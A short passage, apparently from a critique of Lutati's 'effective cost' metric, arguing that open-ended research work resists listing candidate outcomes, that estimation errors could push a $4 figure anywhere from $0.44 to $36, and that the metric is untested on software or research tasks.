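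For open-ended work, nobody knows how to list the candidates. A forecaster would have to decide what counts as a possible research article, how likely each one is to be good, and how far reading another source would narrow the choice. If the estimates of the information needed and the gain per action could each be wrong by a factor of three, the $4 in the example could be anywhere from $0.44 to $36. Lutati has not tested whether effective cost predicts success on software or research tasks, or whether it predicts success better than human time does.
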